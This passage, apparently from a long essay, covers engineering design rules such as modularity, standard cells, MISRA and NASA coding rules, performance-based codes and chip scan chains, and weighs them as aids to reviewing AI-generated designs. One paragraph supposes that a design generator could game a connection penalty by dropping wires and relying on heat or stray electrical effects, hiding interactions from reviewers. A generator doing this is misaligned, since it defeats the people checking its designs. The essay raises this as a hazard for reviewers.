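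Real machines can have many interactions between modules. Sosa, Eppinger and Rowles (2003), in *The Misalignment of Product Architecture and Organizational Structure in Complex Product Development*, studied a large aircraft engine with 54 main components, each designed by its own team. They recorded a dependency whenever one component needed another to function, for example because the other constrained its shape or supplied it with energy. They counted each direction separately, so 54 × 53 = 2,862 dependencies were possible. The engine had only 569 (about 20%), but 338 of those (59%) were between components in different systems, such as the fan and the turbines, each designed by its own group of teams.

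The teams were also less likely to discuss these dependencies. They communicated directly on 81% of the dependencies within a group and 48% of those between groups. For dependencies between the more modular systems, the figure was 36%. A dependency that two teams never discussed isn't necessarily a fault, because a third team may have passed on the information. Still, a reviewer who relies on modules is trusting that somebody has examined the dependencies between them, and these engineers discussed those dependencies least.

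### Interactions outside the interfaces

The figure of 46 checks is correct only if modules affect each other solely through their interfaces. In the aircraft engine, vibration can travel from the fixed vanes of a turbine to its spinning blades. Ulrich mentions that components can also affect each other through heat and magnetism. Modules that exchange no signals can still interfere through a shared power supply, for instance when a motor draws so much current that a controller elsewhere resets. In Thompson's tone circuit, some cells affected how it worked although no wire led from them to the output.

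If heat can spread from any part to any other, the reviewer has to consider all 190 pairs again for heat. Engineers can sometimes avoid this by giving each module a budget. For example, if a supply provides 100 watts and each of four modules may draw at most 25, the reviewer needs to check only four numbers. Budgets work for quantities that add up, but they work badly for vibration, because a small force at the wrong frequency can do a lot of damage.

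A list of interfaces may also be incomplete. Sosa and colleagues found 423 cases in which one component team sought technical information from another, and 74 of these (17%) matched no listed dependency between the two teams' components. They suggest that these conversations may reveal unidentified dependencies. A reviewer of a machine-made design has no such conversations to examine, but could use a record of which parts the generator had to adjust together, if it keeps one.

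For these reasons, modular products still need testing as a whole. Ulrich describes this final test as a search for unexpected interactions, which engineers can usually fix by changing one or two components. In an integral product, a fix tends to involve many components, and engineers can't finish testing any of them in isolation.

### Where the performance cost comes from

Modular designs tend to be heavier because they give up function sharing, in which one component does several jobs. In Ulrich's example, a conventional motorcycle has a steel frame that holds the engine and transmission. Some high-performance motorcycles omit the separate frame because the metal casing around the engine and transmission is strong enough to hold the machine together. A rule requiring a separate frame would add material to do a job the casing can already do.

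The trusses of the city's footbridge could similarly serve as railings if they stand on either side of the deck. Suppose the trusses weigh 8 tonnes, and a modular version needs 1 tonne of separate railings and 0.2 tonnes of brackets to attach them. The modular bridge then uses 15% more steel. But the reviewer can check the railings and the trusses separately, and a maintenance vehicle that hits a railing is less likely to damage the trusses that hold up the bridge.

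Interfaces add weight, as the brackets do, and they also take up space. Designers often save space by fitting components tightly around each other. In a car, the wheel, brakes, suspension and bodywork fit together so closely that a slight change to the wheel cover can require a substantial redesign of the brake disc, because the cover affects how the brake cools.

Ulrich argues that how much performance a modular design loses depends on which kind of performance matters. The brightness of a trailer's rear light depends only on the light, so engineers can perfect it as a module. The trailer's weight depends on every component, and Ulrich says that only an integral design can minimize it. A generator that the city scores on kilograms of steel will therefore tend to produce integral bridges unless something stops it. The restriction need not cover the whole design. The designers of the frameless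 motorcycles kept modular ignition systems and gave up modularity only where it would have reduced performance the most.

### Measurements from phones, computers and aircraft

If modularity makes products heavier and larger, we would expect designers to use less of it in products that have to be light and small. *Tradeoff between Modularity and Performance for Engineered Systems and Products* (Hölttä, Suh and de Weck, 2005) tested this by taking apart a desk phone, a mobile phone, a desktop computer and a laptop, all made between 1996 and 2000. The researchers recorded which components connected to each other and calculated three measures of modularity. The first is high when connections are spread across many components and low when a few components connect to nearly everything. The second is the number of functions per component, which is lower in modular products. The third compares connections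 within modules to connections between them.

| Product | Spread of connections (1 = most modular) | Functions per component | Connections within and between modules (1 = most modular) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desk phone | 0.87 | 4.07 | 0.59 |
| Mobile phone | 0.78 | 4.64 | 0.57 |
| Desktop computer | 0.87 | 4.43 | 0.68 |
| Laptop | 0.83 | 6.00 | 0.55 |

In both pairs, the portable product was less modular on all three measures, although the phones barely differed on the third. Hölttä-Otto and de Weck (2007), in *Degree of modularity in engineering systems and products*, likewise found that products with tight limits on weight or size tend to be integral.

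These figures cover only the designs that designers chose, so we can't tell from them how much heavier a more modular laptop would have been. The 2005 experiment also covered only two pairs of products. But designers had good commercial reasons to make the laptop more modular, such as easier upgrades, so they probably decided against it because they expected to lose something.

Hölttä and colleagues also cite an estimate of the performance difference for aircraft. A conventional airliner has wings for lift, a tube for passengers and a tail for control. Boeing's "blended wing body" concept uses a single shape for all three. Boeing's engineers estimated that it would burn 32% less fuel per seat than a conventional design of about the same capacity. The figure was a projection for an unbuilt aircraft, and the two designs differed in more than their modularity, so 32% is a poor estimate of how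 much modularity alone increases fuel use.

Segerie and Gédéon's modular flower recognizer made three times as many errors as a conventional network on the same task.

### Why machines resist modularity more than digital chips do

*Physical Limits to Modularity* (Whitney, 2002) argues that how much performance a system loses by being modular depends largely on how much power it handles. Digital chips process information and handle only a tiny, incidental amount of power, while engines, transmissions and aircraft exist to move power around.

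Small disturbances don't spread through a digital chip because its components tolerate slightly wrong voltages. In a five-volt circuit, for example, anything from 0 to 0.5 volts counts as a zero. Mechanical systems lack this margin. A jet engine's rotor must be balanced to within about 0.01% or it will destroy itself, and side effects such as vibration can carry about as much power as the engine's main function.

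Components in a chip also draw almost no power from each other, so they behave in a large system as they did when engineers tested them alone. A propeller places a heavy load on the turbine that drives it. Whitney calculates that the turbine would have to be the size of a house, and the propeller the size of a small kitchen fan, for the two to be as isolated from each other as components in a chip. Engineers instead have to design and test the two together.

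Finally, interfaces between electronic parts can be standard because they are bigger than they need to be. The pins that connect a disk drive to a computer bear more force when someone plugs them in than they do in use, so a standard shape has almost no drawback. But in a machine that handles a lot of power, every interface adds weight and has to suit its place. The casing of a car's automatic transmission holds oil, muffles noise, keeps the gears in position and carries the force of the drive. Whitney thinks such machines would be too big, too heavy or too wasteful of energy if designers built them from single-purpose blocks.

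Whitney describes how this affected design work. A microprocessor with 3 million components took about 300 people three years to design, while an airliner with about as many parts might take 5,000 people five years. Chip designers gave up some performance to reduce the design effort. Until about 1980, they could shape each device to fit the available space. They then switched to placing ready-made devices on a grid, which uses space less efficiently but lets them design much larger systems.

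Even chips are not perfectly modular. Whitney concedes that placing too many hot components close together can cause problems that testing them separately would not reveal. Ethiraj and Levinthal, two management researchers, describe how separate teams developed the modules of Intel's Itanium processor. When the project's leaders first put the modules together, the chip was far too big to manufacture economically. Later, small changes to speed up signals in one module disrupted others, and a single change could create work for several hundred people. The wireless chips from Princeton and USC are another exception, since their metal patterns work through electromagnetic interactions that digital designers try to suppress.

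Whitney's argument suggests that demanding modular designs from a generator would usually sacrifice less performance for digital circuits or software than for engines. But the flower recognizer was software, and it still lost a good deal of accuracy. Low power keeps modules from disturbing each other physically, but the task itself may still not divide into separate pieces.

### Modular designs can improve faster

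A modular design that starts out worse may overtake an integral one, because engineers can improve its parts separately. The computer industry is the best-known case. According to Harvard Gazette's *The impact of modularity on the computer industry* (2000), each new computer in the early 1960s had to be designed from scratch, and keeping older programs running was becoming a serious problem. IBM solved this with the System/360, the first modular family of computers. Baldwin and Clark (2000), in *Design Rules, Volume 1*, attribute much of the industry's later growth to modularity, because it let designers experiment freely within a module as long as they followed the shared rules.

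A calculation shows why this freedom is valuable. Suppose a design has four modules, and each attempt at a module has a 50% chance of success. Engineers who design the whole product once get two successful modules on average. If they design it twice and keep the better version, they get about 2.5. If they instead take the better version of each module, every module has a 75% chance of success and the average rises to 3. *The Option Value of Modularity in Design* (Clark and Baldwin, 2002) estimates the value of a modular system by adding up the value of these choices across modules and subtracting the cost of creating the modular structure. The calculation works only if the modules are interchangeable.

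Designers can also choose the wrong modules. *Modularity and Innovation in Complex Systems* (Ethiraj and Levinthal, 2004) simulated firms that each made 30 yes-or-no decisions about a design. The decisions fell into five groups, with strong interactions within each group and a few between groups. The firms did not necessarily know this, and divided the decisions into anywhere from one to 30 modules. In each period, each module's team considered reversing one decision, and did so if that would improve its own module.

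Firms that used the five natural modules improved quickly and levelled off at a score of 0.680. Firms with a single module improved more slowly, reaching 0.663 after 100 periods and 0.685 after 1,000, so the five-module firms' long-run score was less than 1% lower. Firms with 30 modules did much worse, and their scores fluctuated between 0.565 and 0.575. Each team kept making changes that helped its own module and harmed the others. Using three or six modules instead of five made no significant difference.

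Ethiraj and Levinthal conclude that designers who are unsure how many modules to use should err toward too few. This conflicts somewhat with the reviewer's interests, because 20 parts in two modules need about twice as many checks as 20 parts in four. Having too many modules may also be less harmful for a design generator. Teams in the simulation considered only their own modules, whereas a generator normally scores the whole design and would reject a change that made it worse overall. The problem could return if developers gave each module to a separate AI agent and rewarded the agent for that module alone.

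### Penalizing connections

A generator may be able to find suitable modules by itself if it is penalised for connections. In *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013) evolved small neural networks to detect whether certain patterns appeared on both the left and right halves of an eight-pixel image. In 50 trials, they selected networks only by their share of correct answers. In another 50, they also favoured networks with shorter connections, but applied this second criterion only a quarter of the time.

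After 25,000 generations, the typical network evolved with the penalty answered perfectly, while the typical network evolved without it was right 98% of the time. The penalized networks were also far more modular. In 56% of them, the inputs from the left and right halves of the image went to separate modules, which never happened without the penalty. Penalizing the number of connections instead of their length gave similar results.

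The researchers then changed the task so that a pattern on either half was enough. Networks evolved with the penalty typically needed 3 generations to adapt, compared with 65 for those evolved without it. With the two tasks in the opposite order, the figures were 12 and about 222.

Clune and colleagues mapped the possible networks to find out why the penalty helped. Some perfect networks were modular and others were not, so selecting only for correct answers did not favor modular ones. The perfect networks with the lowest connection costs were modular, and the penalty pushed the search towards them. Networks with fewer connections also have fewer numbers to adjust. Clune and colleagues accept the common view that the best integral design usually beats the best modular one, but a search may never find the best integral design. Their experiment could not have measured how much performance is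 lost by choosing the best modular design, because some modular networks were already perfect.

Mengistu, Huizinga and colleagues (2015), in *The evolutionary origins of hierarchy*, found that a connection cost also leads networks to arrange their modules in a hierarchy. Without the cost, the networks did not become hierarchical even when the task was. A hierarchy could help someone review a large design by letting them check a few large modules first and then look inside each one.

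Unlike a rule that fixes the modules in advance, a connection penalty doesn't require anyone to guess how the problem divides. But the resulting modules may not match functions a person would recognize. In 44% of the penalized trials, the networks did not separate the left and right inputs. The penalty also made networks somewhat more modular on a task that had no separate jobs for modules to do, because it needed information from every pixel at once.

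The penalty also applies only to counted connections. These networks existed in a simulation, where signals could travel only through those connections. A generator that tests its designs on real hardware could lower its penalty by removing wires and relying on heat or stray electrical effects instead. The design would look more modular on the diagram but have more hidden interactions for the reviewer to find.

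## Standard parts, coding rules and technical codes

A module is easier to check if the reviewer has seen it before. Many industries therefore build from standard parts and follow shared rules for combining them. Conforming to a standard excludes most possible designs, and it gives the reviewer parts with known failure records and rules that a program can check.

Engineers can easily estimate the value of a part's failure record. Suppose they have used a part n times without a failure, and each use has an independent chance p of failing. The probability of this record is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5% once p exceeds about 3/n. A new joint that passes 100 tests could still plausibly fail 3% of the time. A standard joint with a million trouble-free uses probably fails less than three times in a million. But if a generator puts the standard joint under unfamiliar loads, the record is much weaker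 evidence.

A standard parts list also increases the amount of material a design uses. Suppose the city's footbridge may use only steel sections from a catalogue, and each size has a cross-section 20% larger than the one before. A bar whose ideal size falls between two catalogue sizes gets the larger one. If the ideal sizes are spread evenly between catalogue sizes, the bridge uses about 9% more steel (1.2/1.1). With steps of 10%, it uses about 5% more.

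### Standard cells and a common clock

Most digital chips consist largely of standard cells, which are small ready-made circuits that each do a simple job, such as producing a 1 only when both inputs are 1. A library lists the size, delay and power use of every cell. Engineers use a specialized language to describe what the chip should do, and software chooses the cells, places them in rows and wires them together. Engineers can mostly ignore the physics inside each cell, because the library's designers have already dealt with it.

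The clock lets them ignore what happens while signals are settling. Registers between groups of cells hold their values until the clock ticks, then take in new ones, so the designer has to meet one main condition:

clock period ≥ delay of the slowest group of cells + timing overhead.

A program can check a clocked circuit's timing by adding up the listed delays along every path. Thompson's tone circuit had no clock, so nobody could check its timing this way.

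The overhead is the time registers need to take in and pass on a value, plus a margin because the clock tick doesn't reach every register at the same moment. *High Performance and Low Power Design Techniques for ASIC and Custom* (Chinnery, 2013) measures it in units of the delay of one simple gate driving four others. In a fast design with 12 units of useful work per tick, the overhead is 10 units (45% of the clock period) for a typical standard-cell chip, 4.9 units (29%) for an excellent one and 2.5 units (17%) for a custom chip, whose engineers shape individual transistors and wires. A chip without a clock would not save all of this time, because its parts would need another way to coordinate.

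### The gap between standard-cell and custom chips

In 2001, Chinnery, Nikolić and Keutzer estimated in *Achieving 550 MHz in an ASIC Methodology* that good automated designs were two to five times slower than handcrafted ones. In *Overview of the Factors Affecting the Power Consumption*, Chinnery and Keutzer later found that automated designs used three to seven times more power, and thought that better methods could reduce this to 2.6 times. By 2013, Chinnery put the speed difference at less than a factor of two.

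Chinnery also estimated how much each factor contributed in 2013, for designs that had to be fast. The figures show how many times slower a standard-cell chip is than a custom one, or how many times more power it uses:

| Factor | Typical chip: slower | Typical chip: power | Excellent chip: slower | Excellent chip: power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall organization of the processor | 2.1 | 3.7 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
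| Manufacturing process and its variation | 2.0 | 2.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 |
| Clock and registers | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.2 | 1.1 |
| Design and size of cells and wires | 1.5 | 1.6 | 1.1 | 1.1 |
| Placement | 1.4 | 1.5 | 1.0 | 1.1 |
| Arrangement of the logic | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Type of circuit used for logic | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| Supply voltage | 1.1 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Choice of cells | 1.0 | 1.4 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

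The factors overlap, so multiplying them would exaggerate the total.

Most of the typical chip's disadvantage comes from lacking things that standard cells allow, such as a better-organized processor, so the excellent chip is a better guide to the effect of the restriction itself. The clearest example is the type of circuit, which accounts for as large a disadvantage in an excellent chip as in a typical one. Custom designers can use faster kinds of logic that standard-cell software can't safely handle. These are also harder to review, because some custom cells behave differently depending on what is next to them, and Chinnery notes that commercial software offers little help in verifying unusual kinds of logic.

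A standard-cell chip can even be faster and smaller than a custom one. Toshiba used automated design to remake a processor core that had originally been mostly custom. The new core was 12.5% faster and 30% smaller than a custom version made with the same generation of manufacturing process. Its square layout shortened the wires by 30%. Chinnery estimates that a standard-cell team is about 16 times as productive as a fully custom one, so it has far more time to improve the overall design.

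This advantage may not carry over to AI generators. Chinnery says that custom teams usually lack the resources to exploit every factor in the table. An AI system that could easily optimize every transistor would not have this limit, so restricting it to standard cells might sacrifice more performance than the comparison of human-made chips suggests. But newer manufacturing processes make irregular layouts harder to produce, and Chinnery expected in 2013 that custom layouts would generally have to be built from cells too.

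Standard cells also don't ensure that anyone understands the whole chip. Lee and colleagues report that students and chip designers who use AI sometimes can't explain why the AI's solution works.

### Rules for safety-critical code

Much of the software in cars, aircraft and medical devices is written in C, a language that leaves the effect of some instructions undefined. The same code may therefore behave differently depending on the compiler, the program that translates it for a machine. MISRA C, which a group of British car companies first published in 1998, is a set of rules that restricts programmers to a safer part of the language. Klocwork's *MISRA C:2023 enforcement*, from the maker of one checking tool, lists 200 of the 221 rules as checkable by software.

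NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory was trying a much shorter list on mission-critical software in 2006. Its ten rules, known as the Power of Ten, are mainly meant to make code easier to analyse:

| Rule | Reason |
|---|---|
| No jumps to arbitrary places in the code, and no recursion (functions that call themselves, directly or through others) | Software can trace the order of execution and limit memory use |
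| A fixed upper limit on every loop | The program can't get stuck in a loop |
| No requests for more memory after start-up | Such requests can take unpredictable amounts of time, and programmers often mishandle the memory |
| No function longer than a printed page, about 60 lines | A reader can understand and check each function as a unit |
| An average of at least two checks per function for conditions that should never occur | More checks catch more defects |
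| Each variable visible to as little of the code as possible | Fewer places could have given it a wrong value |
| Functions check the inputs and results they receive | Errors don't pass unnoticed |
| Little use of instructions that rewrite the code before it is compiled | Ten optional sections can create 2¹⁰ = 1,024 versions to test |
| Limited use of pointers, which are variables that hold memory addresses | Pointers make it hard to trace the flow of data |
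| All compiler warnings switched on, daily automatic analysis, and no warnings left | A warning that looks mistaken may be correct |

Suppose a pump controller's main function uses 200 bytes of temporary memory and calls a second function that uses 300, which calls a third that uses 100. If no other chain of calls uses more, the controller never needs more than 600 bytes. With recursion, the second function could call itself any number of times, and a reviewer would have to work out when it stops.

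The limit on loops rules out programs like the five-state Turing machine, whose table gives no indication of when it will stop. A program that obeys the limit can still take a long time, because three nested loops of 1,000 steps each can run the innermost code a billion times, but the reviewer can calculate that number in advance.

These rules can make a program less efficient. A controller that normally stores ten messages but occasionally stores 1,000 must reserve space for 1,000 from the start. The extra memory is negligible on a large computer but may matter on a tiny chip.

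### Whether the rules prevent faults

Rules that make code easier to analyse don't necessarily make it less faulty. *Assessing the Value of Coding Standards* (Boogerd and Moonen, 2008) tested the 2004 edition of MISRA C on software for a device that let phones receive television. The developers had not followed any coding standard, so the code contained thousands of violations. The study tracked each violation through 214 versions of the software to see whether a programmer later changed or deleted the offending line while fixing a fault.

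Fault fixes changed 17% of all lines, so a rule's violations are informative only if more than 17% of them are on lines that a fix changed. Of the 72 rules that the code broke, nine predicted fixes significantly better than chance. For 29 rules, no violations were on lines that a fix changed.

Boogerd and Moonen warn that full compliance might have made the software less reliable, because any change can introduce a new fault. They cite an earlier study in which 15% of changes did so. Suppose code breaks a rule in 100 places, five of which contain real faults. Rewriting all 100 would remove five faults and, at that rate, add 15.

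Boogerd and Moonen (2009), in *Evaluating the Relation Between Coding Standard Violations and Faults*, repeated the test on a larger television component from the same company. Ten of 88 rules predicted the location of faults, but only one of them had done so in the first study. Violations of a single rule made up 83% of the total. Three of the ten predictive rules dealt with converting one type of number to another, and one of the software's architects also suspected these conversions of causing faults.

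These results are a good reason not to rewrite old code just to satisfy a standard. They are weaker evidence against restricting an AI generator, which can follow the rules from the start and avoid risky rewrites. The studies also looked only at where faults were, not at whether compliant code was easier to review. A ban on recursion can help a reviewer limit memory use even if recursive functions contain no more faults than others.

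Boogerd and Moonen suggest starting a project with a few rules that suit it and adding others that turn out to predict faults. The developers of a code generator could do this fairly easily, since the generator would produce plenty of code to learn from. MISRA has also dropped some requirements. The software company Qt notes that the 2025 edition no longer requires each function to have a single point of exit, although some safety standards still encourage something similar.

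### What MISRA says about AI-written code

For decades, engineers have drawn control systems as diagrams and used automatic code generators to translate them into C. MISRA (2025) explains that these generators can produce code with undefined effects, so criteria similar to those for handwritten code can apply to their output. ISO 26262, an international standard for car software, requires engineers to run the same tests on the diagram and the code and compare the results.

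MISRA relaxes some of its rules for this kind of code. In Flaherty's *MISRA-C launches 2025 guidelines for safer C*, Jill Britton of the software company Perforce gives the example of rules against confusing the letter l with the number 1. These matter little if no person will read the code.

MISRA treats AI code like handwritten code, according to a summary by Qt (2026). Parasoft, which sells code-checking tools, says the MISRA committee's reason is that language models lack the deterministic guarantees of diagram-based generators. The code must therefore undergo automatic analysis, review by other programmers and unit testing. This policy helps human reviewers because it keeps the rules that make code readable.

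Language models don't reliably follow coding rules unless someone states them. In *Reducing MISRA violations in LLM-generated code by 83%*, four models wrote C++ programs for 26 tasks. Giving the models a condensed version of MISRA's C++ rules reduced violations by 44% to 83%. The programs worked nearly as well as those written without the rules, except in two of the conditions tested. This suggests that following coding rules often makes a language model's programs only slightly less likely to work, but developers still need a separate checker to catch the remaining violations.

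A program that follows every coding rule can still be dangerous. For example, pump control software may comply with every rule about loops and memory and still open the wrong valve. MISRA warns that compliance with its guidelines does not ensure error-free software.

### Prescriptive and performance-based codes

Technical codes for physical structures can specify either the design itself or how it must perform. A prescriptive code might require a footbridge's railings to be steel bars of a certain thickness. A performance-based code might require the railings to withstand a crowd pushing with a certain force, and leave the material and shape to the designer.

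A reviewer can check a railing against the prescriptive rule with a ruler. The performance-based rule requires a calculation or a test, and the reviewer has to trust that this represents a real crowd. But the performance-based rule permits a lighter railing, or one made from a material that didn't exist when the code was written.

This freedom is the main reason some regulators changed their codes. In 2016 the US Federal Aviation Administration replaced many detailed design requirements for small aeroplanes with performance-based ones, because the old requirements made certifying new technology slow and expensive. Trade is another reason, since a rule that specifies one country's usual construction can shut out equally safe foreign products. The World Trade Organization's agreement on technical barriers to trade requires members to regulate performance instead of design wherever appropriate.

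New Zealand's experience shows the risk. It adopted a performance-based building code in the early 1990s. Over the next decade, builders put up many houses with plaster-like cladding, little or no roof overhang and frames of untreated timber. Water got in, couldn't easily get out, and rotted the frames. In 2009 the accounting firm PricewaterhouseCoopers estimated the economic cost at 11.3 billion New Zealand dollars. The new code was only one of several causes. But traditional houses had protections, such as wide eaves, that mattered more than people realized. A general requirement to keep water out didn't ensure that builders who dropped these protections put something equivalent in their place.

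A design generator is likely to create the same problem more often, because it can drop any traditional feature that doesn't improve the calculated result. A prescriptive code preserves such features even if nobody remembers what they are for.

Regulators can also combine the two kinds of rule. The European standard EN 1990 recommends a limit of 0.7 metres per second squared on the vertical acceleration of a footbridge. Engineers need to check the acceleration only if the deck's natural frequency of vertical vibration is below 5 cycles per second. A city could let its generator choose between a stiff deck that needs little review and a lighter one that needs a detailed vibration analysis.

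Neither kind of code covers hazards that its writers didn't foresee. London's Millennium Bridge swayed sideways when crowds crossed it on its opening day in 2000, and closed two days later. Its engineers had followed the codes of the time, which didn't cover how pedestrians can amplify a sideways sway by adjusting their steps to it.

### AI generators that work within standards

*Closed-loop AI achieves certifiable engineering design*, published in August 2026, describes a generator called the AI Engineer that works under such codes. Its task was to design the floating foundation of a 20-megawatt offshore wind turbine. A language model manages the process and decides what to do when a step fails, while conventional engineering software does the calculations. One program finds an efficient arrangement of material, another scales it up to the required size, and a third adjusts the thickness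 and diameter of the steel tubes. Simulations then test the design in wind and waves.

The rules come mainly from organizations that certify ships and offshore structures, and most of them specify how a structure must perform rather than what shape it must have. For example, the average tilt in operation must not exceed 5 degrees, and the structure must not resonate with the turning rotor. Calculated fatigue damage over 25 years must stay below a third of the level at which failure is expected.

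The researchers compared the AI design with TuQiang, a 20-megawatt foundation that more than 200 researchers and engineers had developed over two years. TuQiang's chief scientist and the chief engineer of its foundation also worked on the AI Engineer. The AI design needs 255.5 tonnes of steel per megawatt, 8.1% less than TuQiang's 278, and costs 8.1% less per unit of capacity.

The China Classification Society gave the design approval in principle after three rounds of questions and some revisions. The generator had recorded every step, so the researchers could trace each question to the calculation behind the disputed figure. Such a record helps a reviewer even when the design itself is hard to follow.

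Approval in principle covers only the concept, so people still have to produce the detailed design, including welding and inspection plans. The simulations can't fully represent breaking waves, so the researchers say that claims about surviving typhoons need a full-scale prototype. The language model's choices also vary between runs, and they recommend repeating the search several times before asking a regulator for approval.

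The AI Engineer also scores its own designs and stops searching when one reaches 85 out of 100. The researchers take the society's approval as proof that this threshold predicts what a regulator will accept. But they submitted only one design, which scored 91, so a design that scores 85 might fail. Steel use and cost make up 55% of the score, while fatigue life makes up 15%. The score is therefore a poor substitute for a safety review, although every design must separately meet the safety limits.

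In 2025 Google DeepMind reported that AlphaEvolve, its system in which language models repeatedly rewrite programs, had improved an arithmetic circuit for Google's AI chips. AlphaEvolve proposed the change in Verilog, a standard language that chip engineers use to describe circuits. The change removed some unnecessary bits, and Google's engineers confirmed that the circuit still worked correctly. Because it was a short edit in a familiar language, they could compare the old and new versions directly. The gain was modest, since the software that turns Verilog into cells had independently made the same saving.

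Both examples show that a generator can improve on human work while following human standards, but neither measures how much those standards reduce performance. TuQiang also had to meet safety codes, so the 8.1% saving shows that the AI Engineer searched the permitted designs more effectively. To measure a rule's effect, researchers would have to run the same generator with and without it. This would work well for a prescriptive rule, such as a required type of joint, as long as both designs met the same safety limits. If the researchers relaxed the fatigue limit instead, the foundation might be lighter only because it was less safe.

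## Building in test access: the example of integrated circuits

Chip makers have measured the effect of one design rule by comparing the same circuit with and without it. The rule, part of a practice called "design for testability", requires extra circuitry that lets engineers set and read the values stored inside a finished chip. Digital chips normally include this circuitry, even though it adds no functions for the user and can make the chip more than 10% larger and noticeably slower.

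### Why the inside of a chip is hard to reach

A factory can produce faulty chips from a correct design, for example when a speck of dust breaks a wire. Engineers often model such a defect as a stuck-at fault, in which one point in the circuit always carries a 0 or always carries a 1. Suppose one input of an AND gate is stuck at 0. To detect the fault, a tester has to put a 1 on both inputs and check the output, which will be 0 instead of the correct 1.

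Testing a gate is easy if its wires lead to the chip's pins, but most gates are far from any pin. Panda (1985), in *An Efficient Single-Latch Scan-Design Scheme*, defines the two properties that matter for testing: controllability, the ease of setting a point inside the circuit to 0 or 1, and observability, the ease of seeing how that point responds.

Storage elements, which each hold one bit from one clock tick to the next, cause most of the difficulty. A chip with 2,000 of them has 2²⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁶⁰², possible internal states, and a fault may have a visible effect in only a few. For example, a 32-bit counter that starts at zero and adds one at each tick takes 2³¹ (about 2.1 billion) ticks to change its highest bit. A tester with access only to the pins might have to wait that long to find out whether that bit works.

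### How a scan chain works

A scan chain gives the tester direct access to the storage elements. Engineers put a selector in front of each storage element. In normal mode, the selector passes on the value from the surrounding logic, and the chip works as usual. In test mode, it passes on the value from the previous storage element. The storage elements then form a shift register, in which every bit moves along one place at each clock tick. The first element takes its value from an input pin, and the last sends its value to an output pin.

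Breuer and Carlan (1982), in *State-of-the-Art Assessment of Testing and Testability of Custom LSI/VLSI Circuits*, set out the test procedure. For the 32-bit counter, it would go as follows:

1. Switch to test mode and shift in a 0 for the highest bit and 1s for the other 31, which takes 32 ticks.
2. Switch to normal mode and let the clock tick once. The counter adds one and stores the result.
3. Switch back to test mode and shift the result out, which takes another 32 ticks.
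4. Compare the result with the correct answer, a 1 followed by 31 zeros.

The test takes 65 ticks instead of 2.1 billion. On a larger chip, the tester would also set the ordinary input pins before the single tick and check the ordinary output pins.

According to Abraham's *Design for Testability* (2020), a scan chain reduces the problem of testing any circuit to testing its combinational logic. This logic sits between the storage elements, and its output depends only on its present input, so software can generate tests for it far more easily than for a circuit with memory.

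The main drawback is the time spent shifting. A tester can shift in each new test while shifting out the previous result, so v tests on a chain of n elements take (v + 1)n ticks of shifting and v ticks of normal operation. Agrawal and Bushnell (2001), in *Design for Testability (DFT)*, add n + 4 ticks to check the chain itself, for a total of

(v + 2)n + v + 4.

Running 500 tests through a single chain of 2,000 storage elements takes about a million clock ticks. If engineers divide the elements into ten chains of 200 and load the chains in parallel, the total falls to about 101,000.

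### Self-test and boundary scan

Built-in self-test moves part of the testing equipment onto the chip. One small circuit generates patterns that look random, and another condenses the responses into a short signature that the tester compares with the correct one. NASA's guide to custom chips for spacecraft says that one version can cut the amount of test data by a factor of 100, but needs more hardware than an ordinary scan chain and slows signals down more. Random patterns also miss some faults. For example, an AND gate with 20 inputs outputs a 1 for only one of about a million input patterns, so a random test may never apply that pattern and may miss a fault that keeps the output at 0.

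Self-test is especially common for memory, which often fills more than 70% of an advanced chip. According to *Automated Estimation of MBIST Area and Test Time in Heterogeneous Memory IPs* (2026), memory self-test takes up more area than any other kind of test circuitry.

Boundary scan puts a storage element beside each pin and links these elements into a chain around the edge of the chip. Engineers can then test the connections between chips on a circuit board without touching them with probes. An industry standard from 1990 specifies four extra pins and an optional fifth, so the same equipment can test chips from different makers.

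### What test access costs

The proportion of gates that a scan chain adds to a chip depends mainly on how much of the chip consists of storage elements. Agrawal and Bushnell count 10 gates for an ordinary storage element and 4 more for its selector. A chip with 100,000 gates of logic and 2,000 storage elements therefore has 100,000 + 2,000 × 10 = 120,000 gates before the scan chain is added. The selectors add 2,000 × 4 = 8,000, or 6.7%. If the same chip had 20,000 storage elements, the selectors would add 80,000 gates to 300,000, or 26.7%.

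This count leaves out the wiring, which can matter a great deal. Agrawal and Bushnell give measurements for a chip with 2,000 gates, where storage elements filled almost half of the cell area. Chaining the elements one module at a time enlarged the chip by 16.9% and slowed its clock by 13%. Ordering the chain to suit the layout reduced those figures to 11.9% and 9%. The module-by-module chain is more orderly and makes debugging and design changes easier, but on this chip it added 5 percentage points to the growth in area and 4 to the loss of speed.

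The next table compares these figures with others from the past five decades. IBM's version, level-sensitive scan design, dates from the 1970s. *Defect Analysis and Built-In-Self-Test for Chiplet Interconnects in Fan-out Wafer-Level Packaging* (2025) covers self-test for the connections between small chips that share a package. The last row concerns chips that repeat their scan tests after installation. It comes from a 2013 study that Mitra, Banerjee and colleagues (2025) cite in *Silent Data Corruption by 10x Test Escapes Threatens Reliable Computing*.

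| Kind of test access | Extra circuitry or area | Other costs | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM's level-sensitive scan design | 5–10% | Minimal effect on performance; slow tests | Breuer and Carlan |
| Boundary scan on a 10,000-gate chip | About 8% (868 gates) | Extra pins, delay and power | NASA |
| Scan chain on a 2,000-gate chip | 11.9–16.9% | Clock 9–13% slower | Agrawal and Bushnell |
| Self-test for connections between chips | 1.4–4.9% | 1.2–6.6% more power | *Defect Analysis and Built-In-Self-Test* |
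| Scan tests repeated in service | 1% | 1% more power, 3% lower performance | Mitra and colleagues |

The rows measure different things, so they don't show that the overhead of test access has fallen. The last row, for instance, covers only the overhead of reusing scan chains already on the chip. Testing can also briefly use too much power, because shifting bits through the chain makes the logic switch at random.

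Partial scan is a compromise in which engineers put only some of the storage elements in the chain. If they chained half of the 2,000 elements in the earlier example, the selectors would add 3.3% instead of 6.7%. They could also leave out elements on the slowest paths, where a selector's delay would force the whole chip to run more slowly. But the tester then has to reach the unchained elements indirectly, so tests are harder to generate and some faults may go undetected.

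Chip designers would add only a limited amount of circuitry to make testing easier. Breuer and Carlan describe a 1972 design method by Reddy that lets testers find every stuck-at fault in a combinational circuit with n inputs using at most 3n + 4 tests. A circuit with 32 inputs would need at most 100 tests, although it has about 4.3 billion possible input patterns. But the method needs so many gates that Breuer and Carlan considered it impractical for most purposes. They thought a practical method should typically add no more than 10% to 20% to the basic design.

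### Which designs the rules exclude

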